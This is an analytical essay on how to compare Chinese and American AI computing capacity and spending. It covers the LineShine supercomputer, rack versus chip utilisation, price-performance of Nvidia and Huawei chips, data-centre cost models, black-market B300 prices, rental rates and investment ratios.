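The TOP500 made China's AI compute look tiny in April 2026, but since June it could also lead readers to overestimate it. That month LineShine, a new machine in Shenzhen, entered the list in first place at 2.198 exaflops, ahead of America's El Capitan at 1.809. It was the first Chinese system to lead since 2017, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). LineShine alone is nearly half as fast as the four fastest American machines combined. Repeating April's calculation with LineShine on the list would shrink China's "dark" compute from 6,000 times the listed amount to about 900 times, although one new supercomputer barely changes how much AI compute the country has.

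LineShine has no separate AI chips. It uses a Chinese-designed general-purpose processor with built-in units for matrix arithmetic. Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, gives the processor's peak as 241 trillion FP16 operations per second, about a quarter of an H100's. The system has 22,680 nodes with two processors each, so its FP16 peak is:

45,360 × 241 trillion ≈ 11 EFLOPS

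That equals about 11,000 H100s, or roughly 20,000 counting 8-bit integer operations, which some developers use to run models. Even the higher figure is about 1% of the AI compute that China's ministry reports and under 7% of xAI's Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s.

At FP64, LineShine's peak of 2.7 exaflops equals that of about 41,000 H100s, so it is much better suited to simulating the climate than to training a language model. In a test by the TOP500 organisers that lets machines do most of the work at lower precision, LineShine came fourth, with 7.9 exaflops to El Capitan's 16.7. LineShine draws about 42 megawatts, or 3.8 kilowatts per H100e, more than three times as much per H100e as OpenAI's data centres.

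The TOP500 is still a reasonable guide to a country's capacity for scientific computing, which it was designed to measure. Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, used the list to rank countries' supercomputing capacity and found that countries with more capacity published more breakthrough papers combining AI and supercomputing. They took their figures for AI systems from a separate source.

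### Full racks and busy chips

Even a correct total includes idle chips. People's Daily reports that the "utilization rate" of China's computing facilities was 71.4% in June 2026, but this is the share of rack space that holds equipment, not the share of time that chips are busy. Xinhua's Chinese report of the same announcement uses the term 上架率, which CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power* (2026) translates more accurately as "rack utilization". An unused server raises this rate as much as a busy one. The figure also covers all data centres, including those with no AI chips.

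There is little good evidence on how busy the AI chips are. If Corvino's rough guess of 20% is right, about 440 of the 2,185 EFLOPS are in use at any moment. Misreading the 71.4% as the share in use would give 1,560.

There are good reasons to expect that many chips are idle. China's central government has told local governments to build "moderately ahead" of demand, which the Hangzhou government's English summary translates as "moderate overcapacity". Tao writes that more than 30 cities are developing AI computing centres, often with subsidies, and that many data centres in the west still focus on general-purpose computing and storage. A local government can therefore meet its goals by opening a centre before anyone has agreed to use it.

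Officials' priorities in 2026 also suggest that they see a problem. The ministry's plan calls for higher utilisation. He Baohong, chief engineer of the research academy where Guo works, said in September that attention had moved from building facilities to whether companies can find and use them, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* that American export controls are pushing China to get more out of the hardware it already has.

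One remedy is to pool compute, so that a company in Shanghai can run its work on idle chips in Guizhou. By March 2026 the national platform had connected 1,370 EFLOPS, or 72% of the total, according to CGTN. But connecting a data centre to the platform may only mean that officials can monitor it. At the end of 2025 the platform could assign work to 110 EFLOPS, or 7% of the total, according to *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), published by CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body. The other 93% was not necessarily idle, because companies like Alibaba and ByteDance fill their own data centres and have little reason to hand them over. People's Daily acknowledges that sharing compute between regions still faces "multiple constraints".

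Pooling helps most with small, separate jobs. A developer training a leading model can't replace one large cluster with twenty half-empty centres of a thousand chips each. This is one reason China can have idle chips while its largest companies try to order $70 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

CCTV News reports that 52 sites in China have more than 10,000 AI chips each. Since 10,000 of Huawei's 910Cs equal about 8,000 H100s, 52 sites with exactly that many would have about 420,000 H100e in total, a fifth of the official figure. Some sites are certainly bigger. The ministry's plan also calls for clusters of more than 100,000 chips, but a cluster of 100,000 910Cs would have only about a quarter of the compute of Colossus 1.

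### Can many weak chips replace a few strong ones?

ChinaTalk uses two invented countries, Nvidiana and Huaweiopolis, to rebut Huang's claim that China can make up for weak chips by using more of them. Both countries have 2 million H100e, but ChinaTalk argues that Huaweiopolis would fall behind because of precision, memory and the links between chips. These three reasons are not equally convincing.

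Precision does favour Nvidiana. Its 300,000 newest chips run twice as fast at FP4 as at FP8, and according to ChinaTalk, developers are starting to train models at FP4. If the rest of Nvidiana's chips are H100s and A100s, the newest ones account for about 1.2 million of its 2 million H100e, so it would have the equivalent of 3.2 million H100e for work that can use FP4. Huaweiopolis, with 50,000 of the newest chips, would have about 2.2 million.

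The argument about memory is weaker, at least for ChinaTalk's example. Most of Huaweiopolis's 6.5 million weakest chips are supposed to be the same kind of chip as Nvidia's H20, which reads its memory at 4 terabytes a second, faster than an H100. If all 6.5 million were H20s, they could read 26 million terabytes a second in total. Nvidiana would reach about 10 million even if its newest chips were all Rubins, so Huaweiopolis might be better at decode, which depends most on memory speed. Its advantage would be smaller if many of the 6.5 million were older general-purpose hardware, as ChinaTalk suggests some are.

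Slow links between chips lengthen training, as a simplified example shows. Suppose each training step on a cluster of strong chips takes 8 seconds of arithmetic and 2 seconds for the chips to exchange results, 10 seconds in total. A cluster of weak chips with the same total FLOP/s also needs 8 seconds for the arithmetic, but if its links are half as fast, the exchange takes 4 seconds and the step takes 12.

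If the owner of the weak cluster follows Huang's advice and installs four times as many chips, the arithmetic takes 2 seconds. Each chip still has to exchange about as much data as before, which takes 4 seconds, so the whole step takes 6 seconds. This is faster than the strong cluster, as Huang would expect. But using four times as many chips only doubles the speed, and adding more can't bring the step below 4 seconds.

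Developers can ease this limit by having each chip do more arithmetic between exchanges, though beyond some point the model learns less from each operation. ChinaTalk also warns that slow links can stop a model from learning properly. This mostly applies when chips carry on without waiting for each other's results. If they wait, slow links only make training take longer.

LineShine is some evidence for Huang's side, because it links more than 45,000 processors that are each much weaker than an H100. Dongarra reports that scientific programs on LineShine keep 84% of their efficiency on average when they run on more of the machine. A drug-screening program keeps 66% when the problem size stays fixed, which is the relevant case for finishing the same job sooner. But drug screening splits easily into separate tasks, so this result is weak evidence about training a large language model.

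The bigger problem for Huang's argument is the supply of chips. To match Nvidia's expected output in 2026, Huawei would have to make about 39 million average Ascend chips, 26 times as many as Epoch AI expects it to make.

His argument is stronger for a single cluster than for a whole country. Matching the compute of Colossus 1 would take about 500,000 average Ascend chips, a third of what Huawei is likely to make in 2026. China could build such a cluster if it gave one developer that many chips, but ChinaTalk points out that this would be difficult because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely for compute.

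## What a dollar of AI computing power buys in China and the United States

Price-performance is the computing performance a buyer gets per dollar. It matters for export controls because US rules limit how powerful each chip sold to China can be. If a chip with half the performance costs half as much, a Chinese company can buy two for the same money, and the limit achieves little.

Epoch AI divides a chip's total processing performance (TPP) by its price to get its price-performance. By this measure, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, so comparisons between chips go out of date quickly.

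Weaker chips do not always cost proportionately less. According to Epoch AI's data, Nvidia's H20 gave about a third as much TPP per dollar as the H100 in 2025. But the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100, and IFP puts its price at $11,500, while Epoch AI uses $26,000 for the H100. A dollar spent on H20s therefore bought about 2.7 times as much memory bandwidth as one spent on H100s, which made the H20 good value for running models even though it was poor value for training them.

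### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

The same split appears when Epoch AI compares Nvidia's B300 with Huawei's Ascend 950DT. It takes about $40,000 as the price of a B300 and assumes $20,000 for the 950DT, which has no authoritative price yet. The FP8 row below applies the same prices to the two chips' FP8 speeds:

| What a dollar buys | B300 | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 operations per second (trillions) | 0.34 | 0.10 | 3.4 times |
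| FP8 operations per second (trillions) | 0.11 | 0.05 | 2.3 times |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 0.20 | 0.20 | none |

Huawei can look far behind or caught up, depending on whether one quotes the first row or the last. Both impressions are right for some kinds of work, since the first row matters more for training and prefill and the last for decode.

The tie on bandwidth also depends on the assumed prices. IFP uses $53,000 for a B300, and at that price the 950DT would offer a third more bandwidth per dollar. If instead the 950DT cost $30,000, the B300 would offer 50% more. The B300 would still win on FP4 at any plausible price, because the 950DT would have to sell for about $5,900 to match it.

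An earlier comparison was even more sensitive to price. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Huawei's Ascend 910B had a third of the H100's performance at a third of the price, so the two gave equal performance per dollar. It used the H100's original retail price of $44,000. Epoch AI's more recent data put the 2023 price at $30,000. At that price, the H100 gave about 40% more performance per dollar than the 910B.

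### A 400-megawatt data centre in each country

Chips are only part of the cost of computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimated the cost of building a 400-megawatt data centre in each country and running it for three years. The American data centre uses Nvidia's NVL72 racks, while the Chinese one uses either Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 or Nvidia's H200. President Trump had just agreed to let China buy the H200.

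| | US, NVL72 | China, CloudMatrix 384 | China, H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | $4.0bn | $2.4bn | $2.4bn |
| AI hardware | $5.6bn | $4.2bn | $13.8bn |
| Electricity | $0.6bn | $0.35bn | $0.35bn |
| Staff | $0.18bn | $0.03bn | $0.03bn |
| Total | $10.4bn | $6.9bn | $16.6bn |
| Output (EFLOPS at FP16) | 248 | 128 | 227 |
| PFLOPS per $1 million | 24 | 18 | 14 |

(ChinaTalk gives the separate costs and the output. The last row divides one by the other.)

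ChinaTalk assumed construction costs of $10 million per megawatt in the United States and $6 million in China. It set aside about 40 megawatts for cooling and other overheads and 48 for ordinary processors and storage, which left 312 for AI hardware. That is enough power for 2,154 NVL72 racks at $2.6 million each or 520 CloudMatrix systems at $8 million each. It also assumed that industrial electricity costs 9 cents per kilowatt-hour in the United States and 6 cents in China, and that the chips run 60% of the time.

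ChinaTalk calculated the output row by multiplying each system's memory bandwidth by 200, rather than using peak performance. It assumed that training does about 200 operations for every byte a chip reads from memory.

ChinaTalk concluded that access to the H200 would bring China close to the United States. Total output would indeed be close, at 227 EFLOPS in China and 248 in the United States. ChinaTalk also wrote that China would get a similar number of FLOPS per dollar, but by its own figures the H200 data centre costs 60% more than the American one and produces less. It assumed a price of $450,000 for a server with eight H200s, within a range of $322,500 to $500,000. Even the lowest price gives only about 18 PFLOPS per $1 million, the same as Huawei's system.

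The assumption of 200 operations per byte also favours the H200. ChinaTalk says an H200 would need an unrealistic 417 operations per byte to reach its peak, but this seems to use the doubled figure on Nvidia's data sheet. With the dense figure, the H200 reaches its peak at about 206, so work that needs more arithmetic per byte would widen the American lead. At 300 operations per byte, the American data centre would deliver 36 PFLOPS per $1 million, CloudMatrix 22 and the H200 still 14.

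Giving both data centres 400 megawatts also favours the United States. It makes sense if power is scarce, which is true in America but much less so in China. A Chinese company with $10.4 billion could build one and a half of the CloudMatrix data centres, and American output would then be 1.3 times Chinese output instead of 1.9 times.

The totals are probably too low for both countries. ChinaTalk counted the electricity used by the ordinary processors and storage but not their purchase price, and it left out the cost of the network between racks for every chip except the H200. A reader pointed out that Jensen Huang puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $40 billion to $60 billion, while ChinaTalk's American estimate works out at $26 billion.

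China's cheap electricity has little effect on how much computing power a dollar buys. Even if electricity were free, the CloudMatrix data centre would provide 19 PFLOPS per $1 million instead of 18.

### The case against selling the B30A

Nvidia wanted to sell China the B30A, a chip planned as half a B300, with one logic die instead of two and four stacks of HBM instead of eight, for about half the price. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) argued that the strength of a single chip hardly matters, because developers train models on large clusters and can connect more chips. It focused instead on price-performance, measured by the cost of a cluster with a given performance.

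IFP estimated this by comparing a B300 cluster with a B30A cluster that has the same total arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, and so twice as many chips. The B30A cluster costs 1.1 times as much for servers and twice as much for networking, but only about 0.8 times as much for energy. In a typical training cluster, these make up 71%, 19% and 10% of the cost:

0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 ≈ 1.24

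The B30A cluster would therefore cost about 24% more, which IFP rounds to 20% and thinks the Chinese government could easily subsidise.

The bigger claim was that chip sales to China would cut the American lead in new compute from 31 times to less than 4. IFP expected American companies to design chips equal to 6.9 million B300s in 2026, with three-quarters going to buyers in the United States. China would make the equivalent of only 167,000, which gives the ratio of 31. IFP then assumed that China would buy 26% of Nvidia's output, matching its share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. That would add about 1.1 million B300-equivalents and cut the lead to 4.0 times, or 3.3 if every chip sold to China meant one fewer for everyone else. In IFP's most extreme scenario, with all American chip companies selling freely, China would get 1.1 times as much new compute as the United States.

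IFP estimates that, with smuggling, the lead without sales is 11 to 12 times rather than 31. The sales would therefore more realistically cut the lead from about 11 times to between 3 and 4, which is still a large loss.

Supporters of sales could also reply that the fall comes from the number of chips sold, which Washington can limit through licences. If China could buy only 5% of Nvidia's output, IFP's method would give a lead of about 13 times, assuming no smuggling. Such a limit would require the government to count the chips, but not to ban their sale.

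The 24% figure is less certain than it looks because it relies on reported prices for the B30A, which never went on sale. IFP used $53,000 for the B300 and $22,500 for the B30A. With Epoch AI's $40,000 for the B300, the same calculation gives a B30A cluster that is about 50% more expensive. China might well pay that too, but it would no longer be fair to describe the B30A as "about half the price" of the B300.

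IFP may also have overestimated how efficiently the larger cluster would run. It counted the cost of a bigger network but assumed that the cluster would use its chips as efficiently as the smaller one, because the B30A has the same balance of arithmetic and memory as the B300. But twice as many chips have to exchange more data, which can take time as well as money. IFP partly conceded this in its December 2025 follow-up on the H200. Industry experts told IFP that running large mixture-of-experts models at the response speeds customers expect would cost 2.5 to 5 times as much on H200s as on Blackwell chips. The main reason is that the H200's fast links connect only 8 chips, compared with 72 in a Blackwell rack. The extra cost for the B30A would probably have been smaller, since IFP expected Nvidia to sell it in 72-chip racks too.

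IFP also rejected Nvidia's argument that its sales to China would take business from Huawei, partly because IFP expected Beijing to keep buying Huawei's chips whatever Washington allowed. Beijing's treatment of the H200 in 2026 suggests this expectation was right, though IFP had also expected Chinese restrictions on Nvidia's chips to be short-lived.

Trump refused to allow exports of the B30A in November 2025 and approved the H200 a month later. IFP calculated that an H200 cluster would cost about 50% more than a B300 cluster for training at FP8, so a dollar would buy about 70% as much computing power. If American developers learned to train at FP4, which the H200 can't do, a dollar spent on H200s would buy only about 20% as much. IFP's estimate of the American lead without any exports also depended on precision, rising from 21 times at FP8 to 49 times at FP4 for the same chips.

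IFP's general point that clusters matter more than single chips is convincing for a chip like the B30A, which is half of a better one. It is less useful for a chip like the H20, whose value depends heavily on the task.

### Scarce chips at a quoted price

Price-performance figures show what one more chip costs, but not how many chips a buyer can get. A Chinese company would need two million 950DTs to match the memory bandwidth of a million B300s. Either purchase would cost $40 billion, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 950DTs in 2026.

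A dollar buys about as much memory bandwidth in China as in the United States, but Huawei produces far less total bandwidth than Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei can make with Chinese HBM in 2026 will together have 1.4% as much memory bandwidth as Nvidia's output. Including chips with foreign HBM or slower memory raises this to 5–6%.

ChinaTalk's article acknowledges that its data centre has the same problem. Filling it with CloudMatrix systems would take about 200,000 Ascend 910Cs, nearly half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Filling it with H200s would take about 236,000 chips, more than the total Beijing was reportedly willing to let into the country.

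American buyers can't always get chips at the quoted price either. New orders for B300s take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to a Taiwanese report cited in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). But Nvidia sells millions of chips a year at roughly those prices, so the quoted price is much closer to what a large American buyer pays.

### Margins, subsidies and software

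The prices of two chips may also cover different things. The price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's large profit margin. Google designs its own chips and, until recently, did not sell them, so Epoch AI uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners as the price. This is one reason Google's TPU v6e gives 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, while Nvidia's much newer GB300 gives 2.3 times as much. Comparing Huawei only with Nvidia therefore understates how cheaply some American companies get their compute.

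The Chinese government may also be keeping Huawei's prices artificially low by paying part of the cost of each Ascend. Blablová and Rahman report that less than half of the chips SMIC makes at 7 nanometres work, compared with 90% at TSMC, and that Chinese chipmaking needs state support to cover its costs. Such a subsidy matters to anyone using the price to judge how efficient China's chip industry is, though not to buyers. The US government's 25% share of H200 sales may instead raise the price for Chinese buyers.

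Software affects how much of a chip's performance a buyer can use. If Huawei's software let a 950DT use only three-quarters as large a share of its memory bandwidth as Nvidia's software does on Nvidia chips, the tie would become a one-third lead for Nvidia. Epoch AI points out that export controls could narrow this gap over time, because they push developers onto Ascend chips, where the developers find faults that Huawei can fix. This is a drawback of the controls, though the effect is small so far.

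### What smuggled chips cost

A chip's price in China can be very different from its price in the United States. The best-documented example is a server with eight B300s, which US rules ban from sale to China:

| Date | Price in China | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Around December 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $0.55 million) | 何 |
| April 2026 | nearly $1 million | 杨 |
| June 2026 | over $1.1 million | 杨 |
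| Early November 2026 | $2.8 million | Downing |
| Late November 2026 | up to $3.4 million | Ferreira |
| Early December 2026 | $3 million, out of stock | 方 |

何 reported that the first price comes from Chinese chip dealers who spoke to the Financial Times. By June the same server cost about $400,000 in the United States, according to 杨, who attributed the rise in China to a crackdown on smuggling routes. James (2026) reported in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that even servers with five-year-old A100s had tripled in price to as much as $82,000.

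Prices more than doubled again in the autumn, when renting abroad also became harder. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia was imposing a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers on its overseas cloud partners. Washington's restrictions on remote access followed on 19 November. A week later, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) put the Chinese price at five to six times the American one.

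These premiums can reverse the comparison between Nvidia and Huawei. At five times Epoch AI's price of $40,000, a B300 costs $200,000 and gives 0.07 trillion FP4 operations per second per dollar, less than the 950DT's 0.10. In June, when the B300 sold for a little under three times Epoch AI's price, it would still have been slightly ahead, at 0.12. Huawei's chip would have given far more memory bandwidth per dollar on both dates. Nvidia therefore offers more arithmetic per dollar in the United States, but Huawei now offers more in China if a buyer can get a 950DT for $20,000.

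These are dealers' asking prices, and nobody knows how many servers are sold at them. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), relaying a South China Morning Post report, says that dealers in Shenzhen had run out of B300 servers by early December and were offering buyers H200s, H100s and even A100s instead. The highest price in the table may therefore be a poor guide to what large Chinese companies pay for most of their compute.

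### Rental prices as a check

Rents are a better guide to scarcity because they show what people will pay to use a chip now. Liquid Compute, a New York startup that tracks more than 200 data centre companies, reports that the hourly rent for a B300 rose from $4.55 in November 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026, then fell to $7.19 by 24 November. Chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age, so a 58% rise over the year to November 2026 means that demand grew faster than supply outside China too.

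After the remote-access rule, rents moved in opposite directions inside and outside China. Liquid Compute's chief executive said that Asian data centres that had been serving Chinese companies had spare capacity and tried to rent it to Americans. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that some owners put thousands of B300s up for sale. Inside China, B300 rents rose by nearly 10% between mid-November and early December, according to 方. These changes are what one would expect if the rule were cutting Chinese companies off from compute, but the Chinese figure covers only a few weeks, and 方 doesn't give the rent itself.

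The highest black-market prices also look hard to justify at American rents. Eight B300s rented out around the clock at $7.19 an hour each would earn about $500,000 a year before electricity and other costs. At that rate, a $600,000 server would pay for itself in about 14 months, but a $3.4 million server would take nearly seven years, and its chips would be badly out of date by then. Anyone who pays $3.4 million must therefore expect much higher rents in China or need the chips for work they can't do any other way.

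## The American lead in AI spending

Governments and investors also compare countries by what they spend on AI. The United States outspends China on every published measure, by a factor of about 6 to 23. The best-known of the high ratios comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of AI statistics, which puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Capital Group, an American investment firm, compares capital expenditure, which is what companies spend on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. In *US vs. China*, it forecasts that the big American technology companies will spend $791 billion in 2026 and their Chinese rivals $118 billion.

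Several other sources measure the gap differently. Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?* (2026) adds up spending since 2022. The credit rating agency Moody's compared the two countries' cloud companies in August 2026, and Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* summarises the findings. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) covers a wider set of Chinese firms.

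| Source | What it counts | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | Private investment, 2025 | $285.9bn | $12.4bn | 23 |
| Stanford HAI | Private investment, 2013 to 2025 | $757bn | $132bn | 5.7 |
| Aberdeen Investments | AI infrastructure since 2022 | $865bn | $67bn | 13 |
| Capital Group | Big companies' capex, 2025 | $425bn | $57bn | 7.5 |
| Capital Group | Big companies' capex, 2026 | $791bn | $118bn | 6.7 |
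| Moody's | Big companies' capex, 2026 | $785bn | $140bn | 5.6 |
| Rhodium Group | AI infrastructure, 2026 | about $800bn | $139bn | 5.8 |

Aberdeen's Chinese total must leave out a lot, because Moody's gives almost the same amount, $65 billion, for 2025 alone.

### Why one ratio is three times the other

Stanford HAI's figure covers money that AI companies raise from private investors, such as venture capital funds. It leaves out takeovers, share sales on a stock exchange, and spending from a company's own profits. Capex covers purchases of long-lived assets, wherever the money comes from.

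The United States and China organise AI development differently. OpenAI and Anthropic are separate companies that need outside investors. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round in March 2025 was more than three times China's total private AI investment that year. Many of China's leading models come from large companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which can pay for them with profits from shopping or advertising. When Alibaba buys chips for its Qwen models, the purchase is counted as capital expenditure, not private investment.

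In 2025 American private investment was 67% as large as the big American companies' capex, while Chinese private investment was 22% as large as Chinese capex. The American percentage is about three times the Chinese one, which explains nearly all of the difference between the two ratios. The rest comes from comparing different years.

The private investment ratio can also change sharply from year to year. Stanford HAI's growth rates imply that it was about 12 in 2024, so it doubled in a year, largely because of a few huge deals. Lee reports in *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised $172 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while Chinese AI startups raised $16.2 billion. The Chinese figure is more than Stanford HAI counted for China in all of 2025, though the two datasets use different methods.

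Adding private investment to capex would count some money twice. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment, including $50 billion from Amazon. OpenAI spends much of what it raises on renting compute from cloud companies, which buy chips to supply it.

### What capex misses

The biggest gap in Chinese capex data is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which publishes no accounts because it is not listed on a stock exchange. Moody's relies on a Bloomberg report that ByteDance plans to spend up to $70 billion in 2026, half of the Chinese total. If Moody's had counted only listed companies, American spending would be about 11 times Chinese spending. Leaving out ByteDance also inflated an older estimate. *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants*, from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, relays the Jinduan Research Institute's estimate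 that American tech giants spent ten times as much as Chinese ones in 2024. Jinduan counted seven Chinese companies but not ByteDance, which spent nearly as much that year as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu combined, according to Silicon UK's *ByteDance Capex Dwarfs Chinese Rivals In AI Spending Boom*. Including it would have cut Jinduan's ratio roughly in half.

State-owned telecom operators also build data centres. Rhodium Group includes China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, as well as Huawei, yet its total is almost the same as Moody's, probably because Rhodium counts only the AI part of each company's spending, whereas Moody's counts all capex. Total capex includes things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and it is hard to say how much to exclude.

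Some AI spending never appears as capex, or appears late. Rhodium Group found that Tencent made about 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments in the second quarter of 2026, nearly as much as its capex of 59 billion yuan, and recorded them under operating cash flow. Leases create a similar gap for American companies. 金融界's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle have promised $2.8 trillion of future spending, including $1 trillion for data centre leases that have not yet begun.

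Companies also spend some of their capex abroad. Microsoft has pledged $17.5 billion for AI infrastructure in India, and Google $6.4 billion for data centres and other cloud infrastructure in Germany. Alibaba plans data centres in Brazil, France and the Netherlands, according to The Daily Star's *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing*. American capex also pays for compute that Chinese companies use. When Tencent leases 100,000 chips from Oracle in Southeast Asia, the cost of buying the chips counts as American spending. If they are Nvidia B300s, Tencent would pay about $6 billion a year at November's market rent, and little or none of that would appear in its capex.

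The American lead looks much smaller when measured by power capacity. International Energy Agency figures quoted by Moody's put data centre capacity at the end of 2025 at 52 gigawatts in the United States and 28 in China, a ratio of less than two to one. These figures include data centres with no AI chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its own building-by-building count finds over 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States.

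The agency expects 100 gigawatts in the United States and 67 in China by 2030. Moody's concludes that the gap will widen. It will widen in gigawatts, from 24 to 33, but the ratio will fall from 1.9 to 1.5. Capex followed the same pattern in 2026. By Capital Group's figures, the American lead grew from $368 billion to $673 billion but fell from 7.5 times to 6.7 times. A headline can therefore report either a growing or a shrinking lead, depending on the measure.

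### Chinese state money

Chinese governments at every level also put money into AI, much of it through guidance funds, which are state-run funds meant to earn a return while supporting industries the government wants to develop. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds invested $912 billion between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI companies. The $184 billion is more than all the private AI investment Stanford HAI counted in China from 2013 to 2025.

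Adding the $184 billion would cut the American lead in investment since 2013 from 5.7 times to about 2.4 times. Including the US government's AI contracts and grants, which Stanford HAI puts at $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, barely changes that ratio. The real lead is probably larger than 2.4 times, because the guidance fund estimate starts in 2000 and some of the money may appear in both counts. State investors have led some of the largest funding rounds for Chinese AI companies, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*.

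Counting state money also lowers the 2025 ratio a great deal, but it can't close the gap. If guidance funds invested the whole $184 billion in the ten years to 2023 and kept up the same pace, they would add about $18 billion to China's $12.4 billion in 2025, and the American lead would fall from 23 times to about 9 times.

Local support is harder to add up. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* says that 80% of Chinese government support for industry is local. According to Moody's, some of it comes as cheap land, green energy, faster permits and tax breaks rather than cash. Local support may also help companies less than its size suggests. CSIS argues that subsidising whole industries creates so much competition that profits fall, as in electric cars, where total profits dropped by a third between 2017 and 2024.

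### Announced totals

Large announcements are even less reliable than spending estimates. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX announced Stargate, a plan to spend $100 billion to $500 billion on American data centres by 2029, but most people quote only the higher figure.

There seems to be no public total for what the partners had spent by late 2026, although construction is clearly under way. Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* values all data centre construction in progress in Texas at $89.5 billion, with Stargate's Abilene campus the largest project. Even if all of that were for Stargate and had already been spent, it would be 18% of $500 billion. Thomas (2026) reported in the Cleanview newsletter that another Texas campus, Stargate Frontier, was well under way in October. But ServerNews' *Stargate*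 (2026) relayed a July assessment that Stargate faced serious risks and was still unproven on the promised scale.

Stargate money also overlaps with capex. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* lists Oracle as the owner of that campus's chips and OpenAI as their user, so the purchase is part of Oracle's spending. In November Oracle said it had secured all the funding for its current round of building, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026). Adding Stargate's $500 billion to the American companies' capex would therefore count much of that money twice.

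Pledges can also shrink. Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, but by early 2026 this had become a $30 billion stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

China's counterpart to Stargate is a government plan to invest 3.8 trillion yuan, about $570 billion, in information infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. Information infrastructure normally includes phone and broadband networks, so the plan probably covers more than AI. It averages about $113 billion a year, less than the $139 billion that Rhodium Group expects Chinese companies to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026 alone. Much of the 3.8 trillion is therefore probably money that companies were going to spend anyway. There seems to be no official figure yet for spending under the plan, whose first year is 2026. Lee also mentions a proposal to spend about 2 trillion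 yuan over five years on a national network of AI data centres, but the government was still working out the details.

### When companies can't buy chips

Chinese capex is low partly because Chinese companies cannot buy the chips they want. According to Rhodium Group, Tencent's capex fell in 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips, while Alibaba, which designs its own chips and has better access to data centres abroad, was less affected. In the second quarter of 2026, as supplies improved, Tencent's capex was 176% higher than a year earlier.

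This makes capex poor evidence of how much China wants to compete. Supporters of export controls can fairly cite low Chinese capex as a sign that the controls work, but not also as a sign that Chinese companies lack ambition, because those companies might have spent more if Nvidia had been able to sell to them. Their $70 billion of orders for Nvidia workstation cards, mostly unfilled, gives an idea of how much more. Moody's expects Chinese capex of $165 billion in 2027, against about $1 trillion in the United States. If Chinese companies could spend another $70 billion, the American lead would fall from about 6 times to about 4. The true effect would be smaller, because the orders are probably padded and some of the cards would replace Chinese chips.

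Jinduan dismisses the export controls as an excuse. It points out that Tencent spent 168 billion yuan on share buybacks, dividends and debt repayments in 2024, more than twice its capex. Tencent clearly had the money, but a company that can't buy enough chips might well return cash to its shareholders, so the buybacks fit either explanation. Tencent increased its spending rapidly once it could get more chips, which suggests that supply was a large part of the problem.

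### Weak demand and thin margins

A better objection is that Chinese companies earn too little from AI to justify spending much more. Rhodium Group estimates that all of China's AI models bring in about $10.7 billion a year, less than 8% of the year's capital spending on AI and roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic report. One reason is fierce price competition. The Daily Star reports that Alibaba cut the price of one Qwen model by 97%. According to Goldman Sachs, cited by Lee, few people pay for the leading Chinese chatbots, and China's big cloud companies get 90 to 95% of their revenue at home. Caixin Global suggests that cheap labour also gives Chinese businesses less reason to buy AI.

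American companies have a similar problem on a larger scale. If OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $107 billion a year, that is only 13% of American capex in 2026. The free cash flow (what a company has left after its running costs and capex) of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan to minus 16 billion.

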